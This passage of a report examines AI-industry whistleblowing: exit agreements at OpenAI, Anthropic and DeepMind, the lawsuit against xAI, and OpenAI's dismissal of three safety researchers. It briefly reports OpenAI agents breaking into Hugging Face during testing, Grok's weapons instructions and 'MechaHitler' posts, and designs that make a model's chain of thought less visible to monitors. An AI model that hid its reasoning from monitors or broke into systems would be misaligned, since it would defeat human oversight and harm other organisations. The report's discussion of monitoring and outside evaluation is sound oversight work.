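Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Refusing let him give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from publishing its secrets.

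After Piper's article appeared on 17 May, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman posted an apology the next day. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, took the blame and told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

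Vox then published leaked company documents, which Gizmodo took to suggest that Altman had known about the clauses after all. His signature was on incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handled staff equity. The papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel vested units or block their sale. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a termination letter that spelled out the 60-day condition. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, but OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon apologised for the distress caused to former staff.

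Altman's signature is good evidence that he approved the terms, but weaker evidence that he had read them closely, since chief executives sign many long legal documents. His apology is also ambiguous, because the "this" he said he did not know about could be the clause itself or its use by staff to pressure departing employees. The signature makes it harder to believe that he did not know the clause existed, but it is not evidence that he knew how staff were using it. An email or meeting note in which someone explained the clause to him would be much stronger evidence that he knew about it.

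At least one former employee has accused Altman in court papers of lying about the exit agreements. Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic, filed a declaration in Musk's lawsuit in 2025. Fortune reported that he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's exit agreement practices and how involved he was in them. This is Markov's own conclusion about what Altman knew, and it conflicts with Altman's public denial.

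OpenAI quickly backed down, writing to former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from the old ones. The exception was staff whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. Senior people are probably more likely to have negotiated such mutual terms, and they are also more likely to have seen how executives behaved.

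Less than a week after Piper's article, OpenAI abandoned terms that Kwon said had existed for five years. This fits Wiblin's argument that modest public pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot. Piper's documents also helped, because the company could not dispute the contents of its own contracts.

### Leike, Toner and Coxon

Jan Leike's first public message about leaving OpenAI was "I resigned." On the day Piper's article appeared, he explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He accused nobody by name and gave no figures, though the *New Yorker*'s later report on the superalignment team's share of computing power supports his complaint about it. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had more to do. Later that month, OpenAI's board set up a new safety committee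 that included Altman, and Leike joined Anthropic. The committee may have been a response to Leike's criticism, but the company was also dealing with other departures and the row over its exit agreements.

In late May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Helen Toner accused Altman by name of withholding information from OpenAI's directors and sometimes lying to them. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She also alleged that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures several times and had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

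Toner described events she had witnessed as a director, but she published no documents, and the evidence for her claims varies. Shivon Zilis's trial testimony supports her claim about ChatGPT. Regulatory filings listed Altman as the fund's owner until OpenAI changed the arrangement in 2024. OpenAI said that his ownership was always meant to be temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Board minutes might show whether he told the directors about it. Sutskever's testimony confirms that he and Altman discussed asking Toner to leave, but not that Altman lied to anyone about it. Her claim about safety procedures matters most, but it is the hardest to check because she did not identify a particular procedure or date on the podcast.

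Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited WilmerHale's finding about product safety, which does not settle whether Altman had given the directors false information. Altman kept his job, and two years later Toner repeated under oath her broader charge about his honesty.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after about three years training models there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his post on X: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both companies of racing to build AI systems that could improve themselves.

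Coxon also named no one, but he came closer than Leike to questioning people's honesty. In the longer statement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish translation, he claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable but admit their fears in private. He was making an accusation about conduct, but he gave no name, date or specific remark, so no one could investigate it and no particular executive had to answer it.

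Coxon's evidence was what he had seen and heard at work. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so. He was mostly raising a safety concern about the industry's direction and did not report that anyone had broken a rule, though articles often call him a "whistleblower". Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* says that he took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race.

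Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he no longer had a financial reason to make the company look good. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised in the same post. Under the terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, a former employee who criticised the company could have lost their equity.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about how seriously staff took the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.

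Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that AI development should slow down, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but does not show how much. Executives were already under pressure, and that summer AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company, Hugging Face.

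On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned it could compel them to appear. At the hearing, their representatives said they were focused on safety.

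Leike and Coxon both won some agreement from inside the companies they criticised, whereas Toner received a rebuttal. An executive can agree that a company should do more about safety much more easily than he can agree that he lied to his board. But Toner's claims about ChatGPT and the fund were specific enough for others to test later.

### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, six of whom withheld their names, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

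- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
- Companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way to take risk-related concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise risk-related concerns about their technologies with those bodies and with the public, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
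- Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness but offering few details. That description is fair, but people who believed their contracts barred them from giving details had an obvious reason to address those contracts first.

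The letter's four principles don't mention criticism of individuals. An employee who alleges that a manager hid a failed safety test is raising a risk-related concern, so the anonymous process should cover it. It is less clear whether the protection against non-disparagement agreements covers criticism of individuals, because it refers to criticism "of the company". Read literally, it would let a firm drop its ban on criticising the company but keep one on criticising its executives. An allegation that a manager bullies staff or takes credit for their work would fall outside all four principles unless it also related to risk. The signatories probably didn't mean to exclude such cases, but staff who rely on a promise modelled on the letter should check whether it mentions officers and employees as well as the company.

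### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get the company's permission before approaching regulators. According to the *Washington Post*, they also said the agreements made staff give up the payments the SEC can award to whistleblowers, and they asked the SEC to investigate. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators. It published its whistleblowing policy that October, as Transformer notes.

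As far as is known, the SEC has announced no penalty against OpenAI over the complaint. The agency often keeps investigations confidential and can close them without an announcement, so the lack of an announced penalty is weak evidence about whether the allegations were right.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose breaks the rule, and the wording of a contract alone can break it too. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC knew of nobody the warning had stopped. The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI.

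The rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities law. If an executive told investors that a model had passed a safety test it failed, an employee could report that executive to the SEC by name, whatever the exit agreement says. If the executive had misled only an internal launch committee, the link to securities law would be much weaker. The rule does not protect someone who tells a journalist or posts the accusation online.

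US labour law protects some criticism that the SEC rule doesn't. The National Labor Relations Act lets employees act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union, and this can include complaining publicly about a boss. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with broad bans on criticism and disclosure. The board's positions often change with its membership, which makes this protection less stable than the text of the act. The act may not protect a warning about danger to the public if it has little to do with working conditions.

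The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who can use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, or whose recommendations on such matters carry weight. Congress excluded them in 1947, largely because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who manage staff for them. The courts have also excluded managers who help to set company policy. A job title alone doesn't determine who is excluded, so a senior researcher who supervises nobody may still be protected. But Leike, who co-led a team, and Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer, would probably both have fallen outside the act. This is a serious gap for complaints that name executives, because the people who work closely enough with executives to have firsthand evidence are often managers.

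Since 2022, California law has generally barred severance agreements from preventing former employees, including managers, from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The protection applies only if the conduct is illegal or the employee has reason to believe it is, so disclosing a breach of a company's own safety policy may not be protected.

### Exit terms now

As far as is known, OpenAI's standard exit papers still contain no non-disparagement agreement, but the number of people bound by mutual ones is not public. Former employees still have confidentiality duties, so they may be free to call an executive dishonest but not to publish an internal document that would prove it.

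Some of Anthropic's past severance agreements also included non-disparagement terms, and some were unclear about whether signers could disclose those terms. In July 2024 the company said that signers could disclose them and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, describes this as a public renunciation of such clauses in severance agreements. It is less clear whether the promise covers a complaint about a colleague's personal conduct.

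Some British employment contracts at Google DeepMind still contained a lifelong ban in late 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had formally objected in September and nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google no longer extends the ban past employment for new hires, but it has not changed existing contracts.

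British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet, since few want to pay a lawyer to find out whether it binds them. One DeepMind employee suspected that the clause was there "to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

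As far as is known, xAI's exit terms are not public. The Future of Life Institute reports that the NLRB found Meta's earlier non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal. Meta has nevertheless used an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director whose 2025 book *Careless People* criticised its leaders by name. It obtained an arbitration order that stopped her from promoting the book. A British member of parliament said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says that the book contains false accusations about its executives, and that she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it.

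## xAI: the lawsuit that names Jimmy Ba

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court. He alleges that xAI dismissed him because he kept warning that its chatbot, Grok, lacked safeguards. He attributes most of the conduct he describes to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who supervised him, but Ba is not a defendant.

Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his account in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). A complaint opens a lawsuit and gives one side's version of events before the other side has answered. Unlike Sutskever's deposition, it is not sworn testimony, and everything in it about Ba is an allegation.

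### Kim's job and his warnings

Kim says he joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and at first reported directly to Elon Musk. Before accepting the job, he asked to talk about safety with Guodong Zhang, a co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. He built the software xAI used to collect training data and evaluate its models. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Ba.

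Kim says his complaints began that month, after xAI released an image generator for Grok. He told Hendrycks and Ba that safety work had too few people and too little support. In January 2025 he warned Hendrycks that Grok could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons, and he says he raised similar issues with Ba. In July he repeated the warning to Keiran Paster, who led a research team. He proposed testing the model more rigorously and training it to refuse dangerous questions.

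Kim's other concern was discrimination. In June 2025 he and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok had political biases and treated racial groups differently. Kim says it did both, and that he told Ba. He moved to the safety team full-time in July. In August he sent a written report to xAI's legal department, and Ba received a copy. He also presented his findings to the head of legal, Lily Lim, and later to Musk.

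All of these were safety concerns about what Grok might do and how little xAI was doing to prevent it. Kim's lawyers write that his complaints "highlighted" Ba's failure to follow Musk's instructions, but they don't describe Kim ever reporting Ba for misconduct. Kim seems to have first complained about Ba by name in the lawsuit, almost nine months after the dismissal.

### The allegations about Ba

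Kim alleges that Ba told him in autumn 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he simply wanted to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, as fast as possible. Later, when Kim, Hendrycks and others asked for stronger safeguards, Ba allegedly replied, "AI safety is useless." He allegedly showed no concern when Kim raised the possibility that Grok could help someone develop anthrax.

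If Ba made these remarks, they are evidence of his attitude, but he broke no rule by making them. The first could also have been a bleak joke. The second is easier to check, because Kim describes other people taking part in those arguments.

The allegation about European rules is more serious. Kim claims that around August 2025, when xAI was releasing its Grok Code 1 model, Ba misrepresented aspects of the model to avoid testing that EU law required. Kim also alleges that Ba indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene". If Ba knowingly gave false information to avoid a legal duty, that would be misconduct under almost any company's policy.

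Kim's lawyers give this episode one short paragraph. They do not identify the false statement, who received it or which rule it was meant to avoid, and they do not explain how Kim knew about it. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models had only begun to apply that month, so people at xAI could have honestly disagreed about what the rules required of a coding model. Comparing what xAI wrote about the model at the time with its internal test results would provide much better evidence than anyone's memory of what Ba wanted. Kim doesn't say that he reported the episode to anyone, so it supports his portrait of Ba but does not involve one of the warnings he says he lost his job for.

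Kim also blames Ba for Grok's posts on X on 8 July 2025, in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". He alleges that Ba had resisted guardrails for the next model, Grok 4. But xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts, so a lack of guardrails on that model does not by itself explain them. xAI apologised and blamed "deprecated code" and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express. Kim's lawyers reject this explanation and attribute the posts to clumsy instructions that xAI had given the model to correct a supposed bias.

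### The dismissal

On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim updated Musk on the bias project. Kim says Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models, and told him that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric the company used. Kim and Hendrycks were planning to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders the following week.

On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and said they should part ways. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left. Kim messaged Musk that night asking for his job back, and says he got no reply.

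According to Kim, Hendrycks later called to say that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason. Kim's lawyers also write that Ba made and withdrew "a series of false accusations" at the meeting. They do not say what the accusations were, although one that Ba withdrew within minutes would be some of their best evidence.

### Why Kim separates Ba from Musk

Kim's lawyers write that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba disregarded his instructions. This account gives Ba a personal motive, because if Musk wanted testing and Ba was resisting it, Kim's presentation could have shown Musk that Ba was not doing his job. It also makes Kim look like someone carrying out company policy rather than a dissenter who refused to accept a decision.

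Praising Musk does little to weaken Kim's case. An employer is generally responsible when a manager with the power to dismiss people uses it to retaliate, so xAI can be liable even if Musk knew nothing. Retaliation claims like this one normally run against the employer, which may be why Kim didn't sue Ba. Not being sued puts Ba at a disadvantage, because he can be a witness but has no right to file his own answer. He would also find it very hard to sue for defamation, because California law protects what people say in court filings.

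The division of blame is less convincing about who was responsible for Grok. Kim's own lawyers write that Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke", and that xAI reprogrammed Grok instead of fixing the underlying bias. They never say who wrote or approved the instructions. By their account, the "MechaHitler" posts could have come from an attempt to give Musk what he wanted.

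The lawyers also don't say whether Musk knew about the dismissal beforehand. He had allegedly criticised Ba to Kim on the Friday, yet Ba still had the authority to dismiss Kim on the Monday. Musk may never have read Kim's message, or he may have agreed with Ba. The lawyers quote no written instructions from Musk about safety testing. If such instructions exist, they would show what Ba had ignored and whether Musk followed up.

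Eight former SpaceX engineers sued both Musk and the company, alleging that he "personally ordered" their dismissals, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. SpaceX had fired them in 2022 over an open letter that criticised his sexual remarks on Twitter. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had told staff that the letter made employees feel "uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied".

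### What Kim has to prove

A retaliation claim requires that the employee made a report the law protects, that the employer took adverse action against the employee, and that the report helped cause that action.

Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* (2026) explains that California generally protects employees who report a suspected violation of law, even if they report it only to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate. Kim therefore did not need to go to a regulator. He also doesn't have to prove that xAI broke the law, only that he had reasonable cause to believe it had. His best evidence is his written report to the legal department, because it shows what he said, when he said it and who received it.

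It is harder to tell whether Kim was reporting something illegal or only something dangerous. His lawyers cite a federal law against distributing instructions for weapons. That law applies when the distributor knows that the recipient intends to use them for violence, and a company seldom knows this about a chatbot user. The lawyers also cite a passage of California law declaring that AI systems "should" not discriminate, but "should" makes it sound more like a statement of policy than a rule a company can break. The consumer protection argument looks stronger. Kim says he believed xAI was telling customers that Grok was safe and unbiased when it was not. A court would still want to know whether his reports contained facts that pointed to this, or whether his lawyers made the connection afterwards.

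Dismissal plainly counts as an **adverse act**. Kim also says he lost unvested equity. An employee whose manager merely stopped inviting them to meetings would find this element much harder to prove.

Kim has to show that his reports contributed to the dismissal, even if they were not the only reason. If he succeeds, xAI must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway for a legitimate reason. One of the statutes he relies on also presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Kim's August report and his September meeting with Musk both fall within that period.

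The timing of the dismissal helps Kim, and so would proof that Ba kept changing his explanation, because people who act for a legitimate reason can usually stick to it. But by his own account, Kim had been complaining for nine months without losing his job. He attributes the timing to the planned presentation, but his lawyers do not state that Ba knew about it or about Friday's conversation with Musk. A calendar invitation or a message could show whether Ba knew. The legal department, Musk and Ba had also already seen the findings, so dismissing Kim could punish him or keep him from pressing the point, but it could not keep the findings from Musk.

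xAI could argue that the project was going badly, which is roughly what Ba allegedly said. Kim's lawyers describe his promotion and the tools he built in detail, but most of that work came before he moved to the safety team. They also allege that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That would be a second bad motive, and it doesn't rule out the first, although it gives a jury a reason for the dismissal that has nothing to do with safety.

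Knowing what happened to others who said the same things to Ba would also help. Kim's lawyers write that most of the safety team left after Kim's dismissal, but don't say whether they resigned or lost their jobs. Hendrycks argued with Ba openly, but he was an outside adviser with little to lose at xAI. He took a $1 salary and held no equity, according to *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile published by SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI.

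Hendrycks is probably the most important witness apart from Kim and Ba. Kim's claim about the changing reasons is secondhand because he heard it from Hendrycks, who could testify to it directly. Hendrycks had no financial stake in xAI, but he does have a connection to Kim. He was executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, while he advised xAI, and the organisation made Kim its president a week before the lawsuit, as it announced in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). xAI's lawyers would ask him about this connection, though it doesn't make him unreliable, and he may have wanted to hire Kim because he had seen Kim's work.

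Kim's lawyers also call his warnings "remarkably prescient", because Grok later produced sexual images of real people without their consent. But the warnings they describe were mostly about weapons and discrimination, and a later scandal is weak evidence of why Ba dismissed him. xAI said in January 2026 that it had disabled the feature and was "committed to making X a safe platform for everyone", according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026).

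### The replies and the state of the case

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Ba did not immediately respond either, The Star reported. He had left xAI in February 2026 and, according to Financial Express, returned to the University of Toronto as an assistant professor. Kim filed three days before SpaceX's record-breaking sale of shares to the public, which brought the case more attention and may have put pressure on the companies to settle. It has no bearing on whether his account is true.

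As of December 2026, there is no public report of a formal answer from the companies, a motion to dismiss or a ruling. Companies often file such papers without press coverage, so the lack of reports is not evidence that they have ignored the case.

Kim's case could also move from open court to private arbitration. SpaceX tried to move the eight engineers' case to arbitration, which they had all agreed to when they worked there. In November 2026 a federal appeals court refused, relying on a law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid such agreements, IBTimes UK reported. Kim does not allege harassment, so if he signed a similar agreement, that law would not help him, and an arbitrator might decide in private whether Ba retaliated against him.

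### Cheong's suit against Meta

Yuet-Peng Cheong, a former product manager at Meta, alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that her supervisor, Maryam Gholami, had told data scientists to raise a forecast of advertising revenue from generative AI by $1.5 billion. Cheong thought the figure came "out of thin air" and feared that Meta could use it to lift its share price. She says that when she told Gholami so, Gholami ordered her to drop the subject and later threatened her with a poor performance rating.

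Cheong took her complaint about Gholami's behaviour to another manager. She claims company policy required him to refer it to human resources, but he went straight to Gholami, who scolded her the same day. Cheong later complained to human resources. She says Meta fired her in June 2023, just after she hired a lawyer to represent her in the resulting investigation. Meta called her claims "without merit" and said it would "vigorously defend against them", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Facebook parent Meta fired whistleblower*. The article included no separate reply from Gholami.

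If Cheong's account is right, the manager exposed her to the person she had accused before anyone could protect her. He also made part of her case easier to prove. A supervisor can retaliate for a complaint only if she knows about it, and Cheong can name who told Gholami and on what day. Kim has good evidence that Ba received his August report, but so far nothing comparable to show that Ba knew about the presentation.

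## OpenAI, October 2026: three safety researchers dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after an internal search for the source of a leak. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three said the company was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

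There is no public sign that any of them had made a complaint about a named person. They criticised the direction of OpenAI and the industry much more than any individual. "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," Korbak had written on X, according to the AI blogger thezvi, adding that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. But their case matters to anyone thinking of accusing a colleague, because an accuser needs evidence and a company can dismiss someone for how they handled it.

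### Their work and the leak inquiry

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read these steps for signs that a model is misbehaving. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper that urged developers to preserve researchers' ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

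The most detailed account of what followed is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, available in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt.

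Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conduct a limited investigation. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he objected internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages after a set time.

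On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI had started looking for the leaker, and its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those chats to disappear.

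California law generally bars employers from demanding to see personal messages, except those they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. The request may have been lawful under that exception. It is unclear whether the researchers felt free to refuse.

A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

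### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and were not the source for The Information's article. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, protect open discussion with other safety researchers and keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders.

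OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They said that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that models should remain monitorable and said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They did not describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes the full statement. KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR the three had each broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

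Most of the statements compared below come from the Hindustan Times article. OpenAI's phrase about "procedures" comes from its first statement, which thezvi quotes.

| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | What neither side has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. | They mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI has not publicly called them the source of the article. | Any finding about who the source was |
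| Outside contacts | Balesni had permission and removed secrets. Talking to METR was Korbak's job. | They acted "outside established company procedures". | The permission, the proposal as Balesni sent it, and the messages |
| Signal | OpenAI leaders cited disappearing messages, which are normal security practice. | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason. | The rule staff had received, and how many others broke it |
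| The executive's email | Wang had asked to lose her access almost a year earlier. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. | The access itself was not a problem. | The access logs, her request and her report |
| The explanation | They received no written account of what they had mishandled. | The investigation was thorough. | The investigators' findings |

Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to reporters. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* adds that he denies having received any from Balesni or Korbak.

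Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have allowed Balesni to talk to Greenblatt without allowing everything he said. Korbak may have broken a rule by using Signal even though talking to METR was his job. OpenAI may also have used real breaches as a pretext, if it would have forgiven them in employees who caused it less trouble.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want messages to disappear, but so would a careful person with ordinary secrets to protect. Sutskever sent his 2023 memo in a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. OpenAI can't judge how suspicious the setting is without knowing how many innocent colleagues use it. The setting also deleted messages that might have cleared the researchers.

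Wang's case should be the easiest to check. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem. Both statements could be true if OpenAI objected to something Wang did with what she read, but the company has not said so, and she denies sharing the email's contents. Logs would show how many emails she opened, and her old request to the IT department would show whether she had tried to give up the access.

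OpenAI has decent reasons to say little in public, since a detailed accusation could expose the secret it wanted to protect or lead to a defamation claim. Those reasons apply much less to telling the three researchers privately what they had allegedly done. California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and lawyers often advise employers to write down as little as possible, so the lack of a letter is weak evidence of motive. But it left the researchers unable to answer the accusation, although OpenAI promises in its own policy to treat the subjects of an investigation fairly.

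Balesni has suggested a third explanation. He wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This is quite plausible, because investigators under pressure to find a leaker may read too much into a secretive phone setting even if nobody wanted to silence a critic. Colleagues who saw only the dismissals could still become afraid to speak.

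### Congress and the outside assessors

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November.

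The lawmakers also wrote, citing the *New York Times*, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left this out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

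There is no public record of OpenAI's answers to the October letter. As of December 2026, there is no public report of a lawsuit by any of the three or of an official inquiry devoted to their dismissals. Casar's party was in the minority when he wrote, so he could request answers but not compel them. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas. A committee could then demand the investigators' file.

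The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic, which had promised assessors access like an employee's. OpenAI does not let the assessors read its Slack and limits whom they can talk to. METR may choose its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, but it had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

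All three researchers objected that these terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. But the dismissals probably did not cause the narrow terms. Balesni himself says assessors were already bargaining over small improvements in access during the week he left.

The dismissals are more likely to affect what staff tell assessors. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. Apollo's terms may make this worse. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee who tells Apollo that a manager hid a test result therefore takes a risk without knowing whether the claim will be published.

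### Leopold Aschenbrenner

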